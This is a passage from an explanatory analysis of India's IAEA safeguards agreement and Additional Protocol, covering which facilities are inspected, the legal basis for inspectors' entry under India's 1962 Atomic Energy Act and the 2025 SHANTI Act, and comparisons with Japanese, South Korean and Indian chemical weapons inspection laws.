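Paragraphs 11 and 12 limit the agreement to the listed facilities, certain foreign supplies and the nuclear material that comes out of either.

India first had to file a general declaration of its civilian facilities, but only after it had determined that the right conditions were in place (paragraph 13). Under paragraph 14, India alone decides when to offer a facility for safeguards, and the IAEA can't hold it to a timetable. The listing takes effect on the day the IAEA receives India's letter. Within four weeks, India must send a list of all nuclear material at the facility.

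When the agreement came into force in May 2009, its annex was an empty table. The first letters arrived that October and covered 14 facilities.

An unlisted plant can also come under safeguards temporarily. If India wants to reprocess spent fuel from a listed reactor in an unlisted plant, it must tell the IAEA beforehand and let it review the plant's design. India may move the fuel only once the IAEA has confirmed its inspection arrangements (paragraph 34). Paragraph 84 allows an arrangement in which inspectors stay in the storage area until the fuel moves into the rest of the plant. If the operator cannot measure or process the safeguarded fuel separately, safeguards cover the whole "campaign", the run between two washings of the equipment. India and the IAEA then agree on which part of the output stays under safeguards. When no safeguarded material remains, the inspectors lose their right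 to enter.

A supplier can insist on a more permanent arrangement. American spent fuel had been accumulating for nearly 40 years at Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai that the United States built. In a 2010 agreement, the United States consented to reprocessing only in "two new national reprocessing facilities", according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), so India would have to build at least one of them before it could reprocess the fuel.

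### What inspectors may do at a listed facility

The IAEA first reviews the plant's design, and may ask only for the minimum information it needs to plan its safeguards. Like Japan and South Korea, India can require the IAEA to examine sensitive design information inside the country, and the documents should stay there as long as inspectors can still consult them (paragraph 42).

Inspectors then visit the plant to check that the operator built it as designed. They do this before the plant starts up or, if it is already running, as soon as possible after it comes under safeguards. In routine inspections, they check records, material and instruments (paragraph 59).

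Paragraph 63 of India's safeguards agreement allows a special inspection if a report from India suggests that one is desirable, or if "any unforeseen circumstance requires immediate action". The IAEA informs its Board afterwards. Under the comprehensive model, which covers South Korea, additional access needs the state's agreement, so the written terms give the IAEA more freedom to inspect a listed Indian reactor than a South Korean one. But the IAEA must give India a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion from a question about safeguards (paragraph 106).

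Inspectors' authority over the operator, as opposed to the government, depends on Indian statutes.

### How often may inspectors visit Narora 1?

Paragraph 67 limits the number of routine inspections of a reactor. The limit depends on the largest of three quantities, each measured in effective kilograms: the nuclear material in the facility, the amount that goes in each year at full capacity, and the maximum amount of fissionable material, chiefly plutonium, that the reactor could produce in a year.

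| Largest of the three quantities (effective kilograms) | Maximum routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
| More than 1, up to 5 | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 2 |
| More than 10, up to 60 | 3 to 12, rising by one for every further 5 effective kilograms |
| More than 60 | No maximum: right of access at all times |

Narora 1, a heavy-water reactor in northern India, shows how the table works. *IAEA Additional Protocol*, an article in the Pakistani journal *CISS Insight*, gives its electrical capacity as 220 megawatts. The other figures below are typical of heavy-water reactors, not measurements from Narora, so the result is an estimate.

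1. A reactor of this kind turns a little under 30% of its heat into electricity, so 220 megawatts of electricity needs about 750 megawatts of heat.
2. Over a year at full power, that comes to 750 × 365 = 273,750 megawatt-days of heat.
3. Each tonne of natural uranium gives about 7,000 megawatt-days before the operator replaces it, so the reactor uses about 39 tonnes a year.
4. A tonne of this spent fuel contains about 3.5 kg of plutonium, so the reactor produces about 39 × 3.5 = 137 kg a year.

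Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight (paragraph 115), so 39 tonnes of fresh fuel is only 3.9 effective kilograms. On that figure alone, Narora 1 would receive no more than one routine inspection a year. Plutonium counts at its full weight, so the year's estimated production is 137 effective kilograms. This puts the reactor in the last row of the table, for facilities above 60 effective kilograms, and it would stay there even if the estimate were twice the true figure. The largest quantity decides the row, so there is no need to work out the inventory.

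Inspectors have a right of access to Narora 1 at all times, whereas a South Korean power reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. The IAEA is unlikely to use its full right in India, because paragraph 57 of India's safeguards agreement requires it to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. In deciding how many to carry out, it must also consider that India has reprocessing plants, which could separate the plutonium (paragraph 68).

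Plants that make fuel have a lower threshold. Inspectors may enter a listed fuel plant at any time if it holds more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material (50 tonnes if the material is natural uranium) or takes in more than that in a year. A plant that supplied two reactors like Narora 1 at full power would exceed this threshold.

### Which facilities are on the list, and which are not?

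IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* (2020) names 29 facilities, 20 of them power reactors.

| Site | Facilities on the list | When the IAEA received notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Fuel Complex, Hyderabad | Six units that make fuel and related materials | October 2009 |
| Tarapur | Reactors 1 and 2 | October 2009 |
| Tarapur | Store for spent fuel; store for nuclear material | December 2012; March 2014 |
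| Rajasthan power station | Reactors 1, 2, 5 and 6 | October 2009 |
| Rajasthan power station | Reactors 3 and 4; reactors 7 and 8 | March 2010; December 2019 |
| Kudankulam | Reactors 1 and 2; reactors 3 and 4 | October 2009; May 2018 |
| Kakrapar | Reactors 1 and 2; reactors 3 and 4 | December 2010; September 2017 |
| Narora | Reactors 1 and 2 | December 2014 |
| Kota, Rajasthan | Plant that makes fuel for heavy-water reactors | August 2020 |

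India met its target of 14 reactors in December 2014, when it listed the two at Narora. It has since listed others before they began to operate. The IAEA published the latest addition in its index to the agreement on 13 January 2023, bringing the total to at least 30.

*Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018), an answer by India's Department of Atomic Energy to a question in parliament, gives the most complete official count of facilities outside safeguards. In December 2018, these were eight operating power reactors (Madras 1 and 2, Tarapur 3 and 4, and Kaiga 1 to 4), four under construction and "all other nuclear facilities". Rajasthan 7 and 8 have joined the list since then.

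At the Tarapur power station, inspectors can enter units 1 and 2 but have no right to see units 3 and 4. In Japan, the IAEA could ask to visit any building on such a site.

India has also kept its fast breeder reactors out of safeguards. The United States wanted them included because they run on plutonium and can make more fuel than they use, but India refused, according to *Facts on India's N-plants*, an AFP report in Dawn. The report describes a 40-megawatt experimental breeder and a 500-megawatt one then under construction, as well as the Rare Materials Project, which produces highly enriched uranium. No enrichment plant is on the safeguards list, and India and the IAEA would have to agree on inspection procedures before India could add one (paragraph 86). Dhruva, the research reactor near Mumbai that makes plutonium for weapons, is also outside safeguards.

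India imports uranium from Canada, France, Kazakhstan and Russia for its safeguarded reactors and uses its own uranium for the rest, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022). Listing a reactor in the annex therefore gives it access to foreign fuel. The American Bureau of Industry and Security also refers exporters to the annex to find out which Indian reactors and fuel plants are under safeguards.

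### Can India take a facility off the list?

India can add a facility on its own but needs the IAEA's agreement to remove one. Paragraph 32 ends safeguards on a listed facility only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it can no longer be used for nuclear work relevant to safeguards. A reactor that still runs or could be restarted does not meet that test. The agreement also has no withdrawal clause. Under paragraph 109, it lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to terminate it. Paragraph 29 refers to a 1973 Board document, GOV/1621, which ties the duration of safeguards to the continued use of the items and the material that comes from them.

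The Department of Atomic Energy described this more optimistically in 2018. A member of parliament had asked how India could "come out of" safeguards in the national interest, and the department replied that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination" for a nuclear facility. The agreement does have such provisions, but they apply to a plant at the end of its life.

Nuclear material can leave safeguards more easily than a facility. Paragraph 30 ends safeguards on material that:

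- goes back to the country that supplied it, under certain conditions;
- leaves India for a country where suitable safeguards will apply;
- is used up, or so diluted or dispersed that no one could practicably recover it;
- is Indian uranium that was under safeguards only because it passed through a listed plant, once it has left the plant and the operator has separated out the plutonium made in it.

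In that last case, the plutonium stays under safeguards (paragraph 9). India can also swap material if the IAEA agrees. For example, it may withdraw safeguarded plutonium in exchange for plutonium from an unlisted plant. The replacement must contain at least as much of the fissionable isotopes, at a similar or higher concentration.

India has less legal room to end inspections of its listed reactors than Japan does. Japan's comprehensive agreement lasts only while Japan belongs to the NPT, and a member may leave that treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India's agreement has no such exit. If Japan did leave, its agreements with its suppliers would probably keep much of its nuclear material under controls.

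### Fuel supply and "corrective measures"

India had reason to worry about accepting permanent inspections in exchange for fuel, because the United States had cut off fuel for Tarapur after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The preamble to the safeguards agreement therefore calls reliable access to the international fuel market, with suppliers in several countries, an "essential basis" of India's consent. It also mentions support for a strategic fuel reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors, and says India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies fail.

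The agreement does not define these measures. India could draw on its reserve or buy uranium from another country. It could also load its own uranium into the listed reactors, but that uranium and the plutonium made from it would then come under safeguards (paragraph 11(c)).

It is disputed whether India could end inspections at a reactor that had lost its fuel supply. India could argue that the preamble to its agreement with the IAEA bases its consent on a fuel supply, and that paragraph 10 preserves its other rights under international law. But a preamble normally helps to interpret a treaty's binding articles and does not override them, and paragraph 32 makes termination a joint decision. The IAEA also does not sell India the fuel, so a supplier's broken promise would not be a breach by the IAEA. If a listed facility stops running because someone has broken a supply arrangement, paragraph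 52(c) requires India to send the IAEA a special report, but it does not mention suspending safeguards.

"Corrective measures" would then most naturally mean finding other fuel. On that reading, India would have little protection if all its suppliers stopped selling at once, for instance after another Indian nuclear test. It would still have to admit inspectors, and would have to run the reactors on domestic uranium or shut them down.

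### What India kept from the Additional Protocol

The 2005 statement also committed India to conclude an additional protocol. A 2006 US law allowed nuclear trade only if India made "substantial progress" towards one. Crail reports that India sent the IAEA a letter in September 2008 listing the measures it would accept from the model protocol, and the IAEA drafted India's protocol from that letter. The Board approved it on 3 March 2009.

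India could choose which measures to accept because the foreword to the Model Additional Protocol requires only states with comprehensive safeguards agreements to accept all of them. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states may select measures, and so may "other States" willing to accept some of them. According to Varadarajan, an Indian delegate introduced the wording on "other States" during the negotiations in the 1990s, about twelve years before India used it.

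| Measure in the model protocol | In India's protocol? |
|---|---|
| Reports on exports of nuclear-related items | Yes |
| Multiple-entry visas for inspectors | Yes |
| Free communications, including automatic transmission from IAEA devices | Yes, for devices at safeguarded facilities |
| Reports on nuclear-related imports | No |
| Reports on fuel-cycle research | No |
| Reports on uranium mines | No |
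| Reports on nuclear installations and fuel-cycle activities within the country | No |
| Complementary access | No |
| Environmental sampling through complementary access | No |

Crail and Varadarajan both state that India's Additional Protocol doesn't provide for complementary access. *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014), on the legal blog Arms Control Law, quotes a report by Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, and Brian Cloughley that also found no provisions for site access. The protocol therefore doesn't let inspectors into any place that the safeguards agreement left closed.

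The export reports are useful mainly for safeguards in other countries. If India sells equipment for a fuel plant to a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can check that the buyer has declared the equipment. India does not have to report where or how it made the equipment. If the IAEA asks about an export, India has to help only to the extent that the answer matters to safeguards in a state with a comprehensive agreement.

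The visas and communications make existing inspections easier. Cameras and measuring devices at a listed reactor can send their data to the IAEA, so an inspector doesn't have to collect it. Varadarajan expected this to reduce the number of visits over time.

India also added its own clause to paragraph 1, under which the protocol may not "hinder or otherwise interfere" with activities outside the safeguards agreement. The United States instead accepted the whole model protocol but excluded access to activities of direct significance to its national security, so it still reports a great deal about its civilian industry. Russia and China accepted a shorter list of measures, much like India's, but unlike India they also report on certain domestic locations, such as enrichment or reprocessing plants, when these do work for states without nuclear weapons.

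### The dispute over the agreement's worth

Few supporters or critics of India's protocol claimed that it was strong. Varadarajan, who admired the negotiators' work, wrote that it involved "virtually no burden". American diplomats in Vienna agreed, but were unhappy about it. In a February 2009 cable, which WikiLeaks later published and Arms Control Law quotes, they reported that India had removed much of what IAEA staff had proposed, and that IAEA officials felt they had wasted their time. Some worried about the precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. Vilmos Cserveny, a senior IAEA official, acknowledged that some would call it a "Mickey Mouse" protocol, but defended it as a step towards bringing India into the non-proliferation system.

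Kelley went further and called the protocol "an empty sham document". His report with Cloughley concerned a possible new uranium plant near Mysore, in southern India, which India had not declared as a nuclear facility. They suspected it might produce enriched uranium for submarines or thermonuclear bombs. The two men acknowledged that India was still formally keeping its commitments, because it had never agreed to declare the plant, but they complained that the IAEA could do nothing about it.

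A commenter on the blog who signed herself Marianne gave the best answer to Kelley. She argued that the model protocol's search for undeclared material "has no meaning" in a country that openly has unsafeguarded plants. An inspector who got into the Mysore plant and found enriched uranium would have found something India was entitled to have. She considered India's protocol weak but not a sham, since its export reports strengthen safeguards in other countries.

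Her answer works for military plants but less well for civilian ones. India has promised not to divert safeguarded material, but anyone diverting it might well use an unlisted building next to a listed one. The fuel complex at Hyderabad has six listed units, and complementary access would have let inspectors take samples from other buildings on the site. India could have accepted complementary access at its civilian sites and kept its weapons plants closed, much as the United States did with its national-security exclusion.

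Other critics could object to the trade deal itself, because imported uranium for civilian reactors frees Indian uranium for the unlisted ones, and no agreement stops India from using their plutonium in weapons. Engineering News reports that India bought about 4,558 tonnes from Kazakhstan in three years, enough to run a reactor like Narora 1 for roughly a century. Safeguards can confirm that this uranium stayed in civilian use, but they can't show what India did with the domestic uranium that the imports replaced. The imports don't prove that India made more bombs, which would also depend on the capacity of its reactors and reprocessing plants and on how many bombs it wanted.

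Indian critics, including retired nuclear officials such as P. K. Iyengar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, argued instead that India was giving up too much. The text supports part of their case. India's duty to admit inspectors is in the binding articles and has no end date, whereas its fuel assurances are in the preamble, and the supply depends on other governments. Military harm is harder to see, because India chose which facilities to list for inspection and left out eight reactors, its breeders and its weapons plants. When a member of parliament asked in 2018 whether safeguards would harm the country's nuclear security, the government said they would not.

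The strongest argument for the agreement is that inspectors can now enter facilities that were closed to them before. Of the 20 reactors on the 2020 list, six were already under safeguards, and Kudankulam 3 and 4 would have come under them anyway as a condition of Russian supply. India built the other twelve. Without the agreement, it could have run them on its own uranium and used the plutonium for weapons. Now it can't legally do so while the reactors remain usable, and IAEA inspectors can check.

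## Which Indian law gives inspectors the right to enter?

No Indian nuclear statute appears to give IAEA inspectors their own power of entry, as Article 68 does in Japan and Article 98(4) does in South Korea. India has managed without one because state bodies run all its power reactors, so the government can order the operator to admit inspectors. That won't work at privately owned plants, which Parliament voted to allow in December 2025.

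### The Atomic Energy Act 1962

The Atomic Energy Act 1962 was India's main nuclear statute for more than sixty years. Section 8 allows a person authorised by the central government to enter any mine, premises or land where he has reason to believe that people are producing or using atomic energy, or processing certain nuclear substances. He may inspect the place and copy documents, but he must show his authority if asked. Obstructing him is an offence.

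Section 8 doesn't mention the IAEA, but it doesn't require the authorised person to be an Indian official, so in principle the government could have given each IAEA inspector a document of authority. The drafters were probably thinking only of Indian officials, since the Act is older than any of India's safeguards agreements. The earliest agreement dates from 1963 and IAEA safeguards in India began in 1969, according to *An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)*, which gives the personal views of Ramakumar, a retired official of the Department of Atomic Energy.

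The government had little need to use Section 8 for the IAEA, because the Act also kept private owners out of the industry. According to *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026), a brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, Section 3 gave the central government, its corporations and government companies complete authority over producing and using atomic energy. Amendments in 1986, 1987 and 2015 let in more kinds of state-owned company and joint ventures. Even so, PRS Legislative Research, which summarises bills for members of parliament, describes licences under the Act as open only to central government entities and government companies.

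India's government controls the companies that run its reactors, whereas Norland's government had no control over the owner of the machine shop. The Nuclear Power Corporation, which runs most of India's reactors, is legally separate from the government, but the government owns it. If a manager turned away the IAEA against instructions, the government could replace him without going to court.

When the state owns a plant, the government can instruct managers in advance to admit inspectors to every part of it, whereas Japan's law gives an inspector no power to enter unless a Japanese official is present. But a manager who ignores the instruction doesn't risk prosecution, and the government can withdraw it as easily as it gave it. The South Korean government also owned the laser centre, and it used its control to keep inspectors out.

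State ownership does not help the IAEA enter private premises. This has mattered less in India than it would in Japan because India did not accept complementary access, so it has not needed a way to get inspectors into ordinary private workshops.

### The Nuclear Controls and Planning Wing

The Nuclear Controls and Planning Wing, part of the Department of Atomic Energy, does much of the administrative work that the NRA does in Japan. According to Ramakumar, it shares responsibility with plant operators for meeting India's obligations under its IAEA agreements, and it also handles nuclear export regulations. The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, which regulates safety, gives consent for installations to operate. Two bodies in the department, SGAC and SGIC, periodically assess how India is implementing safeguards.

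Ramakumar calls the 1962 Act the "mother Act" for all atomic energy work, but he traces safeguards duties to India's agreements with the IAEA and supplier countries. He cites no section of the Act that obliges an operator to admit an inspector. This is consistent with a system run through instructions within one department.

According to Ramakumar, the Wing, the operators and the IAEA spent almost three years intensively preparing the plants for the new safeguards agreement. Operators had to keep new records and send the IAEA electronic accounting reports in a new format. The Wing and the IAEA had to suspend older agreements and move the items they covered to the new one. Installing remote monitoring at a nuclear material store was difficult, and the department had to write policy and regulatory guidelines for the installations.

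All this happened between public bodies that had worked together for decades. A private operator could build the right record systems into a new plant, which is easier than converting an old one. But it would need to know its exact obligations to the IAEA before it signed contracts and designed its control rooms, and the department's internal guidelines would bind it only if a law or licence required it to follow them.

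### What the SHANTI Act changes

The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, 2025, replaces the 1962 Act and the 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents. The government introduced the bill on 15 December 2025, both houses had passed it by 18 December, and the President gave her assent on 20 December.

Section 3 allows private Indian companies, but not companies incorporated abroad, to apply for a licence to build, own, operate and decommission nuclear power plants. Licensees may also transport and store nuclear fuel and make some of it. Press Information Bureau's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)* (2025), the government's explanation of the bill, adds that private fuel work may include enriching uranium up to a threshold. The central government keeps reprocessing, heavy-water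 production and other enrichment, and Section 3(4)(a) gives it control of accounting for fissile material.

The government wants to increase nuclear capacity from 8.78 gigawatts to 100 gigawatts by 2047. If private companies build much of the new capacity, many of the reactors the IAEA inspects could have private owners.

The Act also gives the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board a statutory basis. The government created the Board by executive order in 1983 and kept it within the same administrative system as the reactors it regulated. Oak and Budhwar write that Sections 28 to 31 give the Board's staff powers of inspection, investigation, search and seizure. The search powers could make Indian law stronger than Japan's or South Korea's, where the entry clauses do not authorise inspectors to force their way in.

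Those powers belong to the Board, however, whose main job is safety. PRS describes its task as ensuring the safe use of radiation and nuclear energy. A company could argue that the Board may search for a radiation leak but may not help the IAEA look for missing plutonium, because accounting for plutonium is the government's job. The answer would depend on how closely a court tied the search powers to the Board's safety work.

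The main summaries of the Act, including PRS's summary and Oak and Budhwar's account of the key provisions, don't describe any right of entry for the IAEA. The government's explanation says that the bill improves "safeguards", but it doesn't mention the IAEA. Under the heading "Safeguards and Strategic Oversight", it describes how the Indian state will keep control of the fuel cycle, waste and security, which is close to the opposite of what the IAEA means by safeguards.

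### Is the new Act in force?

Published accounts disagree on whether and when the SHANTI Act came into force. Oak and Budhwar write that it did so with the President's assent on 20 December 2025, while the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* gives 21 December. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill*, the Act takes effect only when the government announces an enforcement date in the official gazette. The state broadcaster's News On AIR report *President Droupadi Murmu grants assent to SHANTI Bill passed by Parliament* (2025) described the 1962 Act as already repealed.

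Under India's General Clauses Act, a statute takes effect on the day of assent unless it provides otherwise, but large statutes often leave the date to the government. Only the trade journal's account describes such a step, which is some reason to prefer it. The date of 21 December may be when the gazette published the text. If the government still has to name a date, the 1962 Act and its Section 8 remain the law until it does. The draft rules published in August 2026 don't settle whether the new statute is in force, because the General Clauses Act lets the government make rules before a statute takes effect.

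Private ownership has not yet begun. The government will consider private companies' licence applications only after it formally issues the rules, according to Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW* (August 2026).

### The draft rules of August 2026

The Department of Atomic Energy published its draft rules and regulations on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 4 September, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. Under the drafts, a "single composite licence" would cover a reactor from construction to decommissioning. They also set out licensing for fuel plants, mines and trade in nuclear material.

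According to Rai's Business Standard report, *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators*, the draft rules would require an operator to keep detailed records of nuclear material, calculate material balances, verify its inventories and appoint an approved officer to take charge of the accounts. None of these duties would require an operator to let the IAEA check the accounts.

Other parts of the draft could make a visit harder, because operators would have to restrict access to sensitive areas and protect sensitive nuclear information. Without an exception for IAEA inspectors, a cautious security manager could reasonably think the rules required him to keep them out.

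### A private reactor with imported fuel

Suppose a fictional company, Surya Atomic, builds a 220-megawatt heavy-water reactor in Gujarat and runs it on uranium from Kazakhstan. The supply terms require safeguards, so India adds the reactor to its list, which it can do without Surya's agreement. Like Narora 1, the reactor probably produces enough plutonium for the IAEA to have access at all times without notice.

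If the night manager at Surya, a private company, refuses to admit two inspectors, India breaches its safeguards agreement. Surya itself does not, because treaties do not normally bind private companies in India unless a statute implements them. The Department of Atomic Energy can telephone the company, but it cannot dismiss the manager. It also cannot simply order Surya to comply, because the Supreme Court held in Thakur Bharat Singh (1967) that executive action against a person's interests needs the authority of law.

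If the 1962 Act still applied, the government could have prepared for this by giving the inspectors documents of authority under Section 8. Under the new Act, it might ask the Board to send staff with search powers. Even if the Board agreed that it had the power, its staff might not arrive until morning, and by then the IAEA's right to come without notice would have lost much of its value. The duty to admit inspectors therefore has to exist before they arrive.

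### Ways to put a duty on the licensee

The government could create that duty in several ways.

| Method | Who can do it | Who has the duty | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New section in the SHANTI Act | Parliament | Anyone the section covers | Whatever penalty Parliament sets; it could also authorise forced entry |
| Rule or regulation under the Act | The central government or the Board | People whose activities the Act regulates | Penalties under the Act |
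| Condition in the composite licence | The central government | The licensee | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Term in a fuel contract | The fuel supplier | The buyer | Damages, or an end to supply |

The simplest way to require Surya to admit inspectors would be a licence condition. Surya would accept it in exchange for the right to run a reactor, so it could hardly complain later that the duty was a surprise. The draft rules allow an "in-principle approval" before a company has chosen its site or technology. The government could state the condition then, while the company can still write it into its contracts with reactor suppliers.

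The government would be reluctant to cancel a working power station's licence over one refused visit, since customers would lose the electricity and someone would still have to look after the fuel. Surya would know this, so smaller penalties would be more believable. A rule could attach them to a refusal, and Section 83 allows the government to revise the Act's penalty amounts.

Sources disagree about who issues the licence. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, and PRS say the government grants licences and the Board gives safety authorisations, while Oak and Budhwar list licensing among the Board's functions. If CAPSS and PRS are right, the condition on IAEA access belongs in the government's licence. This is sensible, because the government made the agreement with the IAEA and controls the accounting for fissile material.

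Section 9 exempts research, development and innovation from licensing, except for sensitive work that the Act reserves for the government. A private laboratory testing imported fuel could therefore hold safeguarded uranium without a licence, so the government could not use a licence condition to make it admit inspectors. The gap would be smaller if the laboratory still needed approval to possess the uranium, because the government could attach the same condition to that approval.

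A rule would reach further, and the government could add one before it finalises the drafts. It would also apply to state-owned licensees, so access to their reactors would no longer depend on instructions alone. The government must lay each rule before both houses of Parliament for thirty days. A rule is valid only if the Act authorises it, and a company might challenge a rule on foreign inspectors if it fitted none of the many subjects that sections 84 and 85 list for rules and regulations.

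Parliament could remove that doubt by adding a section modelled on Japan's. It has already legislated for international inspectors in its Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000. Opponents might object to putting a right of entry for foreign inspectors in the statute that also governs India's military programme. Parliament could address this by limiting the section to items under the safeguards agreement, which would keep the unlisted plants closed to inspectors.

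Whichever method the government chose, it would have to specify who may enter, what identification they need, and which areas and records they may see. It would also have to ban tampering with IAEA cameras and seals, and make an exception to the security rules on access and information.

It should also deal with appeals. A company that disputes an order under the Act can go to the Atomic Energy Redressal Advisory Council, then to the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity and finally to the Supreme Court. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission chairs the council, and its members include the director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where India carries out much of its weapons research. If Surya could refuse entry until the last appeal ended, inspectors might wait years. A clause requiring the company to admit them first and appeal afterwards would prevent that.

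## Can inspectors enter private companies, and can a company refuse?

For decades, India had no legal power of entry for IAEA inspectors and did not need one, because the state owned its reactors. Much of its chemical industry is private, and Parliament did pass an entry law for that industry. India, Japan and South Korea all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary factories to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

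A Japanese or Indian company that keeps these inspectors out commits an offence. In Japan the company risks a fine of up to 300,000 yen (about 2,000 US dollars), while in India the people responsible risk at least a year in prison.

### Which factories the OPCW inspects

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make some plastics. Schedule 2 falls between them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule.

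*Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for the officials who escort inspectors in India, gives the thresholds. It is published by NACWC, India's National Authority for the Convention. A plant that makes 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it, and at 200 tonnes the OPCW may inspect. The inspection threshold for unscheduled organic chemicals is also 200 tonnes, so a factory can be subject to inspection even if it has never handled a chemical useful for weapons.

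The state collects declarations from its companies and sends them to the OPCW, which chooses plants to visit. There, inspectors check that the work matches the declaration and that no one is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The state gets at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a plant that makes Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals. In Japan, notice arrives about ten days ahead, according to a 2026 briefing from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which administers the Convention there. Those ten or so days leave far more time to get a court warrant, if one is needed, than the 24 hours' notice the IAEA gives for complementary access.

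Under the Indian manual, the government must get the team from Delhi to the site within twelve hours of its arrival. The plant's managers then brief the inspectors for up to three hours on its layout, safety rules and confidential areas. The inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at the others. The team then has another 24 hours to write a preliminary report, which an Indian escort countersigns.

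As with the IAEA, a state can reject individual inspectors. Under the Convention's verification rules, as translated by Japan's Foreign Ministry, the state has 30 days to object in writing to a proposed inspector, and silence counts as acceptance.

### The statutes compared

Japan's power of entry is in Article 30 of the *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, Japanese Law Translation). India's is in section 19 of its Chemical Weapons Convention Act (NACWC, *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*), and the penalties are in NACWC's *Offences and Penalties*.

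| | The Convention | Japan's 1995 Act | India's 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Declared plants above the thresholds; any location in a challenge inspection | Places that handle toxic chemicals or their ingredients, and any other place the OPCW designates | Businesses dealing in scheduled chemicals or making certain organic chemicals; chemical weapons sites; any location in a challenge inspection |
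| Escort | The state may send one | A trade ministry official must attend, and in some cases a Foreign Ministry official too | An enforcement officer must attend |
| Notice | 48 or 120 hours to the state for plants in Schedules 2 and 3 and unscheduled plants | No separate period for the occupier | No separate period for the occupier |
| Questions | Inspectors may interview staff with government representatives present | Inspectors may question the people concerned | Inspectors may interview staff with an enforcement officer present |
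| Samples | The plant or the state normally takes them; the OPCW may send them to approved laboratories | The minimum necessary for testing, without payment | Inspectors may take samples and analyse them on site; no sample may go to a laboratory abroad |
| Penalty for refusal | Left to each state | Fine of up to 300,000 yen | One year to life in prison, and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees |

Japan's clause admitting OPCW inspectors closely resembles the one that admits the IAEA for complementary access. It also covers "other places as designated by the international organization", so an occupier can't avoid an inspection on the grounds that he has no licence and handles no listed chemical. Unlike IAEA inspectors on those visits, OPCW inspectors may question people, and anyone who refuses to answer or answers falsely can be liable to the same fine.

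The Japanese official at the inspection must try to ensure that it goes smoothly and complies with the Convention. The ministry can also send staff from the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a public testing body, to observe. After the inspection, or when the OPCW or another member state asks a question, the ministry may order the people concerned to submit a report.

The fine is less than a third of the maximum for refusing the IAEA, but both the company and the employee who turned the inspectors away can be fined. A convicted company can also lose its licence to make or use the most dangerous chemicals, because Article 5 bars anyone fined under the Act from holding one for three years. Few companies have such a licence. A plastics manufacturer that uses phosgene only has to notify the ministry of its production, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by letting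 inspectors near a new process.

India's penalty is far harsher. Section 45 sets the same prison term for obstructing an inspector as section 40 sets for making chemical weapons. Read literally, section 45 could apply to a plant manager who delays the team for an afternoon, but a court would probably read it together with section 21, which covers only wilful conduct and accepts a "reasonable excuse" for not complying with an inspector's request. Directors and managers are liable as well as the company, unless they can show they didn't know about the offence or took proper care to prevent it.

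No court may hear a case under the Indian Act unless the central government, or an authority it names, approves the prosecution. This lets the government drop trivial cases, but the government could also protect a company that kept inspectors out if it feared their findings would embarrass it. The one-year minimum sentence may also make officials reluctant to prosecute anyone for a short delay.

The Indian government has quicker ways to put pressure on a company. Under section 10, as given in NACWC's *Establishment of the National Authority and Its Powers and Functions*, the National Authority can order a plant to close or order the supplier to cut off its electricity or water. The company can appeal to the central government. Japan's Act provides no comparable power over a plant that has no licence to suspend.

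### South Korea's Act

South Korea joined the Convention in 1997 and passed laws to implement it, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018). A United Nations table of the country's weapons legislation lists a 2006 Act that bans chemical and biological weapons and controls the production and trade of certain chemicals and biological agents. The table cites Article 4(2) for the ban on making such weapons. The entry does not show how the Act would treat a factory owner who turned inspectors away.

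The Chemical Weapons Convention requires South Korea to give inspectors the access listed in the first column of the table above, but leaves the power of entry and the penalty for refusal to Korean law. Under the same constitutional rule that lies behind the Nuclear Safety Act's entry clause, only a statute can authorise a compulsory visit. An OPCW inspector can therefore enter without the owner's consent only if a clause in the chemical weapons Act covers both entry by OPCW inspectors and the premises.

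In April 1999 the OPCW's Executive Council made a decision on the *Draft Agreement Between the Republic of Korea and the Organisation* (1999), which concerned the OPCW's privileges and immunities. As with the IAEA, immunity does not give inspectors the right to enter a factory.

### Protecting trade secrets

The Japanese Act has no clause on trade secrets. It limits inspectors to "the scope specified by the Chemical Weapons Convention", so a company has to rely on the treaty's protections and on the Japanese official's willingness to insist on them.

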